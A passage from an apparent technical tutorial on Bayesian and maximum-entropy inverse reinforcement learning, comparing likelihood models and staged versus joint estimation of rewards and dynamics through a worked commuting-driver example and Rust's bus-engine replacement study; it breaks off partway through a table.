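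Five trips from the fork cannot settle it, because no decision follows the arrival and the two kinds of Q-value are equal. An earlier decision separates them. Suppose the driver with θ = 1 first chooses at home between a train, with reward 0, and the car, which leads to the fork, and ignore discounting over so short a time. There are three candidates for the value of reaching the fork:

- 0.6 if the driver expects to take the better road;
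- 0.461 if the driver expects to err as often as the Boltzmann formula predicts (0.769 · 0.6);
- 0.732 if the driver expects to have good reasons for either choice (½ · log 4.320).

The probability of taking the car is then 0.769, 0.716 or 0.812. The first figure comes from optimal Q-values, which describe an odd expert who errs at every step but always plans as if there will be no more errors. Rawat and Rust call the soft version the internally consistent one. The second figure would better fit a forgetful driver who is aware of being forgetful.

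### Probabilities for whole trajectories

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, left individual actions aside and assigned probabilities to whole trajectories. Many distributions over trajectories match the average features of the record, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. They chose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, so as to build in no preference that the features do not require. When the dynamics are deterministic, the result is

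P(τ|θ) = exp(β · R(τ)) / Z(θ)

where R(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ and Z(θ) sums the numerator over all possible trajectories. (They have no β, which the reward weights absorb.)

Two trajectories with the same reward therefore have the same probability. The Boltzmann model with optimal Q-values does not guarantee this. If the train, the short road and the long road were each worth 0, the trajectory model would give each a probability of one third. The Boltzmann model would give the train one half and each road one quarter, because the two roads share the probability of taking the car. Ziebart and colleagues make the same point with three paths between two places, and call the effect label bias, a term from work on sequence models. They regard it as a fault because the route with the highest reward may not be the most probable.

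The trajectory model, which gives equal probability to trajectories with equal reward, has its own problem: its predictions can depend on how the observer defines the actions. If the observer records the two lanes of the short road as separate actions, there are four routes instead of three, and the probability of taking the car rises from two thirds to three quarters, although the driver has no meaningful new option. A model based on optimal Q-values keeps this probability at one half.

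Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks. They fitted each model to a fifth of the usable trips and used it to predict the other 7,403. The most probable route under the trajectory model shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, against 77.3 per cent for the Boltzmann model with optimal Q-values and 72.4 per cent for predicting the fastest route. The average log-probability of a withheld route was −6.85 under the trajectory model and −7.91 under the Boltzmann model, a factor of about 2.9 in probability per route. Part of that gap may come from the fitting, in which they compared each recorded route only with other reasonably good ones. They also treated the road network as deterministic, so the test doesn't show how well the trajectory model predicts when outcomes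 depend on chance.

### Chance outcomes in the trajectory model

For dynamics that involve chance, Ziebart and colleagues multiply the numerator by the transition probabilities:

P(τ|θ,φ) ≈ exp(β · R(τ)) · ∏ₜ T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ;φ) / Z(θ,φ)

The transition probabilities in the numerator are the same for every θ and cancel from the posterior. Those inside Z(θ,φ) do not cancel, because there each one multiplies an exponential that contains θ. The driver has three possible trajectories, so

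Z(θ,φ) = φ · exp(β) + (1−φ) · exp(−βθ) + 1

For θ = 4 this is 5.911 + 0.00007 + 1 = 6.911. The first two terms belong to the short road, so P(short) = 5.911 / 6.911 = 0.855, compared with 0.5 in the Boltzmann model. For θ = 1 the trajectory model gives 0.856, so a fourfold increase in the penalty for being late hardly changes the predicted choice.

This happens because the trajectory model treats lateness as something the driver can avoid while still taking the short road. For θ = 4, it puts the chance of being late on that road at about 1 in 88,000, when the true chance is 1 in 5. A single late trip by the short road therefore favours θ = 1 by about 400 to 1, since its probability is 0.0039 for θ = 1 and 0.0000097 for θ = 4. The factorised likelihood gives 0.769 · 0.2 against 0.5 · 0.2, or about 1.5 to 1, all of it from the choice of road. On the full record, the trajectory model gives θ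 = 1 a posterior of 0.997. This depends almost entirely on one traffic jam, since the posterior would have been 0.495 if the fourth short trip had also been on time.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the fault by moving the transition probabilities inside the exponential, where each adds log T to the reward. An expert in this model can choose any possible outcome by accepting a penalty of −log T. In the *Primer*'s example, a transition that happens half the time has a penalty of log 2. For the driver, a punctual arrival has a penalty of log(1/0.8) = 0.22 and adds β · 1 = 2, so the gain exceeds the penalty at any θ.

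The formula above is an approximation. In the exact version given by Ziebart and colleagues, the outcome of every action is fixed first, and the expert then chooses among the trajectories that remain possible. To avoid summing over all such outcomes, they assume that chance has little effect on behaviour and that the normaliser is the same for every outcome. The second assumption does not hold for the driver with θ = 1, whose normaliser is 8.39 on a clear morning and 1.14 on a blocked one.

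Keeping the exact version would not fix the model, because it still assumes that the expert chooses after the outcomes are settled, like the driver who hears about the jam on the radio. It therefore gives that driver's 73 per cent chance of taking the short road, and one late arrival still favours θ = 1 by about 355 to 1. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) replaces the original heuristic argument with the minimisation of a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. This justifies the model better, but the model still doesn't fit a driver who cannot foresee jams.

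In practice the error is slightly different, because the 2008 algorithm takes action probabilities from the formula but then uses the real transition probabilities to compute which states the expert will visit. This makes the predicted arrivals realistic, but P(short) is still 0.856 for θ = 1 and 0.855 for θ = 4. An observer who used these two figures in the policy term would learn nothing from the five trips and end with a posterior of 0.50. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from demonstrations, includes a task called RiskyPath that tests for this fault. An algorithm that mishandles chance may infer from this task that the reward favours a risky path.

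### Maximum causal entropy

The entropy of a trajectory comes from both the expert's choices and the environment's responses, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the environment's contribution "bonus entropy". The short road's arrivals have a bonus entropy of 0.50. This alone would make a driver with θ = 4 take the short road with probability 0.62, even in a model that kept the chance of lateness at 0.2.

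*Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) describes a related problem. A distribution over trajectories is achievable only if it factors into a policy and the given dynamics, and the distribution with the highest entropy may not factor this way. The one in the driver example does not, because it changes the chance of lateness from 1 in 5 to 1 in 88,000.

In 2010, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by counting only the entropy of the choices, with each action conditional on the states up to that moment and not on later ones. Rawat and Rust write the problem as

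maximise E[ −Σₜ γᵗ · log π(aₜ|sₜ) ] over policies π

subject to the policy's expected discounted features being equal to the record's. The dynamics are now a fixed part of the problem. Solving it with Lagrange multipliers, one per feature, gives the Boltzmann formula with soft Q-values, and the multipliers are the reward weights. This is the policy that economists had derived from Gumbel shocks.

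A policy that matches the driver's record takes the short road with probability 0.8. This requires β · Q(short) = log 4, so Q(short) = 0.693 and θ = 0.53. The same value of θ maximises the policy term. A Bayesian observer uses the same policy as a likelihood and combines it with a prior.

This works exactly only if the features describe choices. If the observer matched arrivals instead, matching three punctual trips in five would require P(short) = 0.75 and matching one late trip in five would require P(short) = 1, so no policy could match both.

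The two entropy models differ in how they average over chance. The score of the short road, which enters the exponential, is

- trajectory model: log Σₛ' T(s') · exp(β · R(s')) = log(0.8 · exp(2) + 0.2 · exp(−8)) = 1.78 for θ = 4;
- causal model: β · Σₛ' T(s') · R(s') = 2 · (0.8 − 0.8) = 0 for θ = 4.

The first is never smaller than the second, and the gap grows with the spread of the outcomes, so an expert described by the trajectory model appears to seek risk. If a single outcome has probability 1, the logarithm undoes the exponential and the scores are equal. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the two models are identical under deterministic dynamics in the finite, undiscounted problems it covers. With φ = 1, both give P(short) = 0.881. Discounting can make the models differ again when there are several decisions. In the example of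 three worthless routes, soft Q-values with γ = 0.9 give the car a probability of 0.651 instead of two thirds.

| Model | What it assumes about the expert | P(short), θ = 1 | P(short), θ = 4 | Posterior for θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, optimal Q-values | errs now, plans as if it never will again | 0.769 | 0.5 | 0.721 |
| Soft Q-values | has unrecorded reasons, or is as random as its average features allow | 0.769 | 0.5 | 0.721 |
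| Trajectory model, exact | knows chance outcomes before choosing | 0.728 | 0.705 | 0.997 |
| Trajectory model, approximate | can buy chance outcomes | 0.856 | 0.855 | 0.997 |

Soft Q-values are the safer default when the expert makes a sequence of decisions and plausibly has reasons that the data don't record. Causal entropy alone is a weaker argument for them. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care how random their policies are, and the derivation they mention from the cost of gathering information covers only a single decision. Optimal Q-values are still reasonable for an expert who makes occasional slips. The trajectory model is suitable only when chance has little effect on the outcome.

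### Independent choices or a single policy

All these likelihoods multiply the probabilities of separate actions or separate trips. Ramachandran and Amir justify the product by the expert's stationary policy, but it needs more than that. θ must also determine the policy completely. If two drivers with the same θ can have different habits, each trip is evidence about the driver's habit as well as about θ, and the trips are not independent given θ alone. The likelihood is then an average over policies:

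P(actions|states,θ) = ∫ ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) · p(π|θ) dπ

The usual product is the special case in which p(π|θ) puts all its weight on the Boltzmann policy.

Suppose each driver settles on a frequency of taking the short road and keeps it. Given θ, this frequency has a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions, with the Boltzmann probability as its mean. If the distribution's parameters add up to 2, every frequency from 0 to 1 is equally likely when θ = 4. The probability of the five choices is then 0.0402 for θ = 1 and 0.0333 for θ = 4, and the posterior probability of θ = 1 falls from 0.721 to 0.547.

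The gap widens as the record grows. After 25 trips in the same proportion, 20 short and 5 long, the posterior of θ = 1 is 0.991 if the choices are independent and 0.552 if the driver has a fixed habit. More trips would take the posterior towards 1 under independence, but only to 0.553 under a fixed habit. By then the observer knows the habit almost exactly, but a habit of 80 per cent short trips is only slightly more typical of one θ than of the other. An observer who assumes independence when the expert has a fixed habit will therefore be far too certain, and increasingly so with more trips. Watching more drivers would help, because each driver's habit is a separate draw. Five drivers with the same θ and one trip each bring the posterior back to 0.721.

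In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) treat the policy as a separate unknown. Their method learns from several demonstrations, which may come from one expert with different tasks or from different experts with the same task, and its priors express how similar the tasks or policies are. They also place a prior directly on how close to optimal the policy is, which they consider more natural to specify. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) also uses a joint prior on rewards and policies, and presents it as a generalisation of Ramachandran and Amir's approach.

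In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) apply the idea to people who repeat the same mistake, so that their errors do not average out as independent noise would. Their model starts with a distribution over whole policies and updates it as the person acts within a single episode. It predicted human behaviour as accurately as models trained to imitate people, with far less data. The tests covered prediction and collaboration, so they support the claim that people's errors persist, but they do not show how much less certain about rewards an observer should be.

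### An unknown rationality coefficient

β has been 2 throughout, but a real observer rarely knows it. Ramachandran and Amir admit in a footnote that the probabilities should be conditional on their α too, and then treat it as a fixed parameter for simplicity.

β and the rewards always appear as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. Ramachandran and Amir note that rescaling the rewards after inference doesn't change the optimal policy, but it does change the Boltzmann probabilities unless β changes to compensate. The observer therefore has to fix the scale of either β or the rewards. Brown and Niekum make the absolute values of the reward weights add up to 1, because the loss they want to bound could otherwise take any size. In the road example, a punctual arrival is worth 1, which fixes the scale.

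Even with the scale fixed, different pairs of β and θ can give the same choice probabilities. A driver with β = 2 and θ = 1 and a driver with β = 4 and θ = 2.5 both have β · Q(short) = 1.2 when φ = 0.8, so no number of trips at that φ can distinguish them. Trips during a week of snow with φ = 0.5 can, because the first driver would then take the short road with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.047.

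If the prior on β is independent of θ, the observer averages the likelihood over that prior. Suppose β is equally likely to be 0.5, 2 or 5. For θ = 1, the policy term is then 0.0463, 0.0807 or 0.0390, which averages 0.0554. For θ = 4 it is 0.03125 at every β, because this driver is indifferent between the roads. The posterior for θ = 1 is then 0.639. An observer who fixed β at 5 would get 0.555, because a driver with θ = 1 and β = 5 should almost never take the long road, and this one took it once in five trips. The normaliser is needed here too, because without it the score for θ = 1 is exp(2.4β), which grows without limit as β increases.

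β may also vary from one situation to another. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant with a function of the state, β(s), to capture people who choose well in some situations and badly in others. This is plausible, but it makes the reward harder to infer. At any one state the choice probabilities depend only on β(s) times the difference in Q-values. If β(s) can take any positive value at the fork, choices there can show which road the driver prefers but not how strongly. The observer needs a prior that keeps β(s) similar across states, or evidence about β from states where the rewards are known.

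### Demonstrations meant to teach

An expert who knows that someone is watching may choose actions for what they reveal. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, model such a teacher in three steps. An expert who is merely doing the task follows the Boltzmann formula. An observer applies Bayes' rule to that formula and obtains P(R|τ), the posterior for each reward R after trajectory τ. The teacher then chooses a demonstration according to how well it would lead this observer to the true reward:

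P(τ|R, showing) = P(R|τ)^κ / Σ_τ' P(R|τ')^κ

where κ (α in the paper) sets how strongly the teacher favours informative demonstrations.

Suppose the driver makes one trip to teach an observer who begins with equal priors. Taking the short road would raise the observer's posterior for θ = 1 to 0.606, and taking the long road would raise the posterior for θ = 4 to 0.684. With κ = 4, a teacher with θ = 1 takes the short road with probability 0.931. A teacher with θ = 4 takes it with probability 0.100, even though both roads are equally good for that driver. One trip on the long road therefore favours θ = 4 by about 13 to 1 if the observer knows it is a lesson, but by 2.2 to 1 if it is an ordinary trip.

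This calculation applies the formula to the driver's choice of road. If the formula were applied to whole trajectories, including arrivals, the sum in the denominator would again treat a late arrival as the driver's choice. Ho and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming deterministic transitions. The teacher also chooses a demonstration as a whole, so the actions in a longer lesson are not independent.

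People do change their behaviour in this way. In the first of two online experiments, 59 participants moved to one of three goals on a grid. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, the second group took the route that better revealed their goal on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, against 1.05 for the first group. In the second experiment, coloured tiles were either safe or lost participants points. Participants doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it detoured across several safe colours and sometimes looped on them.

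A standard algorithm that did not model teaching recovered the rewards more accurately from the showing group. So the wrong likelihood can do better with a teacher's demonstrations than the right one does with ordinary behaviour, at least in small tasks like these. It can also overestimate θ. If θ could take any value, an observer who saw many trips by the teacher with θ = 4, and took them for ordinary driving, would infer a θ of about 9.5 from the 10 per cent of short trips.

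## Estimating the dynamics first and the reward second

So far the observer has known that φ = 0.8. Suppose now that only the driver knows it. The observer must then use the record of five trips alone to estimate both how reliable the short road is and how much the driver minds being late.

A common approach is to take one unknown at a time.

1. Estimate the dynamics from the transition term. With three punctual arrivals and one late one, this term is φ³ · (1−φ), which is largest at φ̂ = 0.75. When the dynamics have no special form, the same rule gives, for each state and action, the share of recorded visits that led to each next state.
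2. Put φ̂ into the Q-values and infer θ from the policy term. Here Q(short) = 0.75 − 0.25θ, which is 0.5 for θ = 1 and −0.25 for θ = 4. The policy term is then 0.0768 for θ = 1 and 0.0126 for θ = 4.

With equal priors, the posterior for θ = 1 is 0.859. An observer who knew the road would have arrived at 0.721.

The 0.75 is a plug-in estimate, a single value that the observer then treats as the truth. The second step also assumes rational expectations, because it uses that value as the driver's own belief.

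The main advantage of this approach is that it reduces computation, which mattered a great deal in 1987. The first step only requires counting transitions, with no Bellman equation to solve, and the second estimates the reward under a single set of dynamics.

### Replacing bus engines

Rust's study of Harold Zurcher is the classic example of staged estimation. Keeping an engine for another month meant running costs that rose with mileage, and replacing it meant paying a large sum at once and starting again from zero miles. In the linear version of the model, the rewards are

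R(x, keep) = −0.001 · c · x

R(x, replace) = −RC

where x is the mileage class of the engine, RC is the cost of a replacement and c sets how fast running costs rise. Each action also has its unrecorded extra ε. The pair (RC, c) plays the part of θ, and the distribution of monthly mileage plays the part of φ.

The company's records covered 162 buses in eight groups. Rust used the four newest groups, 104 buses with 8,156 monthly observations, because he had replacement costs for them and the buses within each group did similar work. Zurcher replaced 60 engines in these groups. Across the whole fleet, mileage at replacement ranged from 82,400 to 387,300.

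According to the records, a replacement cost $9,499 for the newer buses in groups 1 to 3 and $7,513 for the 1975 buses in group 4. Yet Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines 57,600 miles earlier on average.

The estimation had three stages. In the first, Rust sorted mileage into 90 classes of 5,000 miles and counted how many classes a bus moved up in a month. For groups 1 to 3 the shares were 0.301 for none, 0.688 for one and 0.011 for two. In the second stage he held these shares fixed and searched for the RC and c that maximised the policy term. Each trial pair needed its own solution of the Bellman equation, so he placed one loop inside another, an arrangement he called the nested fixed point algorithm. With the full data set, one evaluation took about four minutes on an IBM PC, one of which went on the Bellman equation. The third stage maximised the full likelihood over all the parameters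 at once, starting from the values that the first two had found. (He called the likelihoods of both earlier stages "partial", so in his paper the term also covers the transition term.)

For groups 1 to 3, the third stage gave RC = 11.73 and c = 4.83, with standard errors of 2.60 and 1.79. For group 4 it gave 10.08 and 2.29. These estimates are in units of the unrecorded ε, but the known price of an engine lets us convert them to dollars. By Rust's account, Zurcher acted as if monthly running costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on a newer bus and by $1.70 on an older one, though the printed estimates give $3.91 and $1.71. This would explain the puzzle, because the newer engines cost more to replace but Zurcher expected them to become expensive to run sooner.

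For groups 1 to 3, the full log-likelihood is −2708.37. The transitions contribute −2575.98, again about 95 per cent, and the choices contribute −132.39. (The archived data give −2570.97 for the transitions, a gap that two bus-months in different classes would account for.) The test of whether Zurcher looked ahead nevertheless depends almost entirely on the choices. The test statistic, twice the difference in log-likelihood between a discount factor of 0.9999 and one of 0, is 4.76, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. The choice part alone gives 4.72.

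That result depends heavily on the assumption that running costs rise linearly. The choice parts that Rust reports for other cost curves give lower statistics of 2.74 for a square-root curve, 0.42 for a quadratic and 0.23 for a cubic. The statistic is zero if costs may follow any curve. A stronger argument against a short-sighted Zurcher, which Rust also makes, is that the implied costs are implausible. With a discount factor of 0, the linear estimates imply that running costs rise by about $126 a month for every 5,000 miles. A bus with 300,000 miles on its engine would cost about $7,500 a month more to run than one with a new engine, when a new engine costs $9,499.

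For group 4, the two versions of Zurcher predict the same demand for engines at the actual parts price of $4,343, but demand changes much more in the short-sighted version when the price rises or falls. Engine prices had hardly varied, so the record offered no direct test of the predictions at other prices.

### A coding error in the first stage

The program that sorted the odometer readings into classes rounded them up when it should have rounded down. In most months this did not affect the change between readings, because both the old reading and the new one were one class too high. After a replacement, however, the count starts from zero, so the program recorded a bus that then drove 3,000 miles as moving up one class when it had moved up none.

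The error affects 27 of the 3,864 months in groups 1 to 3 and 33 of the 4,292 in group 4, the same as the numbers of engines replaced. Correcting it raises the share of months with no change of class in groups 1 to 3 from 0.301 to 0.308. It also lowers the transition part of the log-likelihood to −2592.90 and the total to −2725.28. The choice part is therefore −132.38, almost unchanged, and the test statistic is still 4.76.

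The costs don't seem to change either. With 90 classes, fitting the model to the corrected data returns the same RC and c to four decimal places. That match is limited evidence, because the search stopped before the gradient of the likelihood reached zero and may never have left its starting values. With 175 classes, the replacement cost rose only from 11.726 to 11.736. The first-stage mistake did little harm here because it affected fewer than 1 per cent of the months and shifted the mileage distribution only slightly.

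### How first-step error reaches the reward

The driver's record is much shorter, and a single arrival can change the conclusion. If all four short trips had been punctual, the plug-in estimate would be φ̂ = 1, and the observer would treat lateness as impossible. Q(short) would then be 1 for any θ, and the posterior would stay at 0.5, so the observer would learn nothing about the driver.

The table gives the posterior for each possible number of punctual arrivals, with the choices fixed at four short trips and one long trip. The third column is the probability of that number when the true φ is 0.8.

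| Punctual arrivals out of four | φ̂ | Probability | Posterior for θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.410 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.410 | 0.859 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.154 | 0.9998 |
| 1 or 0 | 0.25 or 0 | 0.027 | above 0.9999 |

The driver's choices are the same in every row, and the correct answer for someone who knows the road is always 0.721. In about 18 per cent of cases, the observer becomes almost certain that θ = 1 merely because the traffic was bad that week.

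A standard remedy for extreme estimates is to add imaginary observations, such as one punctual trip and one late one. With four punctual arrivals, φ̂ is then 5/6 and the posterior improves to 0.630, but with three, φ̂ drops to 2/3 and the posterior worsens, rising to 0.977. Smoothing removes impossible events from the estimated dynamics, but the observer still treats a single estimate as the truth.

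An error in φ̂ changes Q(short) more when θ is larger. Since Q(short) = φ − (1−φ)θ, an error of 0.05 in φ̂ changes Q(short) by 0.05 · (1+θ), which is 0.1 for θ = 1 and 0.25 for θ = 4. The observer's predictions of behaviour are worst for the candidate to whom lateness matters most.

With a sequence of decisions, the errors can accumulate. Suppose that using the estimated dynamics misjudges the expected value of the next state by at most δ, whatever the present state and action, and that the immediate reward does not depend on the next state. The error in a Q-value is then at most γδ from this step plus γ times the largest error at the next one. Solving for the largest error gives

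|Q̂(s,a) − Q(s,a)| ≤ γδ / (1−γ)

With γ = 0.9 the bound is 9δ, and with γ = 0.9999, as in the bus study, it is 9,999δ. The effect on the policy term is usually far smaller, because that term depends only on differences between Q-values. An observer who overestimates every Q-value by the same amount will still predict the right choices.

### Understated uncertainty

Even a good plug-in estimate has an error, and the second step takes no account of it. The size of the omission is easiest to see if θ can take any value. When the driver takes the short road with frequency p, the θ that fits best is

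θ̂ = [ φ̂ − log(p / (1−p)) / β ] / (1−φ̂)

At p = 0.8 and φ̂ = 0.8 this is 0.53, and each 0.01 of error in φ̂ moves it by about 0.077. A correct variance therefore has two parts:

Var(θ̂) ≈ V + (dθ̂/dφ̂)² · Var(φ̂)

V is the variance that the second step reports when it takes φ̂ as exact. The second part is what the first step adds.

Suppose the record has 500 trips, 400 of them by the short road, and 320 of those punctual. The second step alone gives a standard error of 0.28. The standard error of φ̂ is 0.02, which contributes 0.15 and raises the combined standard error modestly, to 0.32. If the observer then obtains toll records for another 4,500 trips, which show the choice of road but not the arrival time, and the frequencies stay the same, the standard error from the second step alone falls to 0.09, while the true one falls only to 0.18. More data on choices cannot reduce the uncertainty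 about the road as long as the observer estimates φ from arrivals alone.

Rust warned that his second-stage standard errors might be wrong for this reason. The third stage corrects them by estimating both sets of parameters together. The corrected standard errors were nearly identical to the second-stage ones. Rust had estimated the mileage shares precisely from thousands of bus-months of data, and the errors in those estimates were almost uncorrelated with the errors in the cost estimates.

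For the driver's five trips, the full likelihood in the third stage is highest at φ = 0.785 for θ = 1 and at φ = 0.883 for θ = 4. At these values it favours θ = 1 by only 1.44 to 1, compared with 6.1 to 1 for the plug-in estimate. The driver knows the road, so frequent use of it is evidence that it is reliable, especially if the driver hates being late. The first step discards this evidence because it uses only the arrivals. An observer who wants a posterior rather than just the best-fitting values has to average over φ, as the next section explains.

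Staged methods can also estimate the expert's policy in the first step. In an approach that Rawat and Rust trace to Hotz and Miller in 1993, the observer counts how often the expert took each action in each state. Those frequencies and the estimated dynamics give the value of continuing to behave as the expert did. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the observer needs to solve a fixed set of linear equations only once, before searching for the weights. But the estimated policy adds a second source of noise.

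Rawat and Rust describe a way to remove most of that noise. In 2002, Aguirregabiria and Mira showed that, in their version of the method, small errors in the estimated policy have no first-order effect on the reward estimates. The policy is the expert's best, so a slight departure from it hardly changes its value, just as a small step from the top of a hill hardly changes one's height. This argument does not cover errors in the dynamics. A driver's value for the short road changes by 1+θ for each unit of φ, however well the driver chooses. Later methods adjust the equations for the reward to make them insensitive to other kinds of small first-step errors too, but they rely on large samples and would not make an estimate from four arrivals reliable.

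### Actions the expert never took

Suppose the driver had taken the long road on all five trips. With no short trips recorded, the transition term is 1 for every φ, so the first step has no data for estimating φ. The choices still provide information about θ, but how much depends on φ. The posterior for θ = 1 would be 0.038 with φ = 0.5, 0.021 with φ = 0.8 and 0.221 with φ = 0.95.

This problem is systematic because experts avoid actions they expect to turn out badly. The demonstrations therefore often include no outcomes for the action that would reveal most about what the expert dislikes. More demonstrations from the same expert may not help, since a good driver with a reason to avoid a road will keep avoiding it.

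Rust avoided a mild form of the problem by making an assumption. Engine replacements were rare, so he had few observations of what happens after one. His model uses the same distribution of monthly mileage for both actions and changes only the starting point, which is the present mileage after "keep" and zero after "replace". The dynamics after a replacement can then be estimated from the thousands of months without one. This assumption is reasonable for a bus, which follows its timetable whatever engine it has, but would be a poor one for two roads with different traffic.

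The data were also sparse at high mileages. Beyond 300,000 miles, a cubic cost function implied that the chance of replacement would rise steeply, and a quadratic one implied that it would eventually fall, but both fitted the data about equally well. To settle the matter, Rust asked Zurcher, who looked at the replacement curves and picked the ones for linear and square-root costs, in which the monthly chance of replacement levels off at 7 or 8 per cent. Few observers can consult the expert, but those who can may learn more by asking about situations missing from the data than by collecting more data on the usual ones.

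Without such help, an observer can restrict the inference to state-action pairs that occur in the data. In an appendix on unknown dynamics, Bajgar and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities by counting and then apply the prior only to the rewards of those pairs. This avoids inventing dynamics for untried actions, but it leaves their rewards unestimated. The other option is to collect transitions from someone else. An observer who sends a test car down the short road a hundred times learns φ well enough to estimate the reward in the second step, even though those trips give no information about the driver's preferences.

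### Methods without a model of the dynamics

Some methods skip the estimate of T(s'|s,a) and go straight from recorded transitions to Q-values. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, write both the reward and the Q-values as weighted sums of features of the state and action. They then choose the weights of the Q-values so that, on average over the record, each Q-value matches the reward of that step plus γ times the Q-value of the next recorded step. The solution has the form

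w_Q = C · w_R

where w_R holds the reward weights, w_Q the weights of the Q-values, and the matrix C depends only on the record. The observer computes C once and puts the resulting Q-values into the Boltzmann formula. With a uniform prior, the log of the policy term has no false peaks, so a standard search finds the best reward weights quickly. The method returns these weights alone and not a full posterior.

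The method is still subject to first-step error. If every state-action pair has its own feature, it gives the same Q-values as counting transitions, using the observed shares as transition probabilities and evaluating the policy seen in the record. For the driver, it would average the rewards of the four short trips, (1 + 1 + 1 − θ) / 4 = 0.75 − 0.25θ, which implicitly uses the same estimate of the road, and the posterior would again be 0.859. With fewer features than pairs, the method can also assign a value to an untried action, but only by assuming that the action resembles others that share its features.

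A second algorithm in the same paper drops C, fits the Q-values directly to the choices, and needs no transitions. It produces a policy and a set of Q-values, but computing rewards from these would require the dynamics.

Tossou and Dimitrakakis tested both algorithms on blackjack, a 32 × 32 grid and noughts and crosses, with between 10 and 10,000 demonstrations. In blackjack, the first algorithm did better than all the competing methods, even though those methods were given the dynamics. On the grid, where moves failed 30 per cent of the time, the second algorithm was slightly ahead when data were scarce. These are small problems, and the competing methods date from 2011 or earlier. The tests also scored the resulting policies in the same environment that produced the demonstrations, so a method can do well with the wrong reward if that reward leads to the right behaviour there.

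AVRIL (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) brought the idea to neural networks. One network gives a mean and variance for the reward, another gives the Q-values, and training penalises the pair when they violate the Bellman equation on recorded transitions. As described earlier, AVRIL failed to mark the unvisited −30 square as bad in Bajgar and colleagues' 2024 comparison on a nine-square grid. Its posterior gave high confidence to this wrong estimate, even though no demonstration had entered the square. AVRIL learns a single set of Q-values and ties the rewards to it, which made the posterior so narrow that the true rewards of both the goal and the obstacle were extremely unlikely under it.

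The same flaw is much harder to see in tests of performance. Bajgar and colleagues compared AVRIL with their own sampler, ValueWalk, on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a simulated spacecraft. Neither method had a model of the environment. With 15 demonstrations, both performed nearly as well as the expert, and ValueWalk reached that level with fewer. ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours of computing, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

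*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* aims to keep AVRIL's speed without its overconfidence. Its method, QVIRL, learns a distribution over Q-values, including how they vary together, and derives the reward posterior from it. The paper reports strong results on tasks including two Atari games, and describes QVIRL as the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. The posterior is trained only where there are data, so the paper does not claim to have solved the coverage problem and recommends adding transitions from the learner's own attempts or from other people's behaviour.

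Using recorded transitions directly can also introduce a bias of its own. Each recorded step shows one next state, while the Bellman equation needs the average over all of them. Rawat and Rust show what happens if a method simply minimises the squared gap between the two sides of the equation on recorded steps:

expected squared gap = squared Bellman error + γ² · variance of the next state's value

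The second term depends on the Q-values being fitted, so the method can reduce the gap by making good and bad next states look more alike. For the driver, this would mean understating the difference between a good day's traffic and a bad one. GLADIUS, a 2025 method that Rawat and Rust discuss, trains a second network to predict the average next value and subtracts the variance. To identify the rewards, it also has to assume that the reward of one action in each state is known.

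The choice between counting and these newer methods depends largely on how much the observer knows about the form of the dynamics. In 2025, Adusumilli and Eckardt combined recorded transitions with Hotz and Miller's two-step approach and added a third step to correct for noise from the first. Rawat and Rust report that the two concede their estimator is less precise than full maximum likelihood when the dynamics follow a known formula with a few parameters, as monthly mileage does, but expect the advantage to reverse as the model of the dynamics grows richer. For a road with one unknown probability, counting arrivals is hard to improve on, and observing more of them is a better use of effort than adopting a newer method.

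## Inferring the reward and the dynamics together

The two-step method of the last section ignores what the choices reveal about the road, and it treats one estimate of φ as the truth. An observer can avoid both faults by keeping θ and φ unknown at the same time. With A(θ,φ) for the policy term and B(φ) for the transition term, as before, Bayes' rule gives a joint posterior:

P(θ,φ|D) = A(θ,φ) · B(φ) · P(θ,φ) / P(D)

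Adding this up over φ gives the posterior for the reward, and adding it up over θ gives the posterior for the road.

The arrivals provide evidence about φ through B, and the choices provide it through A, because the driver planned with φ. This section still assumes that the driver knows the true φ. The parameter θ appears only in A, but the arrivals still affect what the observer concludes about θ, because the same choices can support different values of θ depending on whether the road is good or bad.

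### The driver on an unknown road

Suppose the observer thinks that φ is either 0.8 or 0.5, with equal probability whatever the value of θ. There are then four pairs of candidates, each with a prior probability of one quarter. For four short trips, three of them on time, and one long trip, the calculation is:

| θ | φ | Policy term | Transition term | Product | Joint posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
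| 1 | 0.8 | 0.0807 | 0.1024 | 0.00827 | 0.616 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.03125 | 0.0625 | 0.00195 | 0.146 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.03125 | 0.1024 | 0.00320 | 0.238 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.0000048 | 0.0625 | 0.0000003 | 0.00002 |

The two rows with θ = 1 add up to 0.762. If the choices stay the same and the arrivals change, so does this figure:

| On time, out of four | φ = 0.8, from arrivals alone | φ = 0.8, from the whole record | θ = 1, from the whole record |
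|---|---|---|---|
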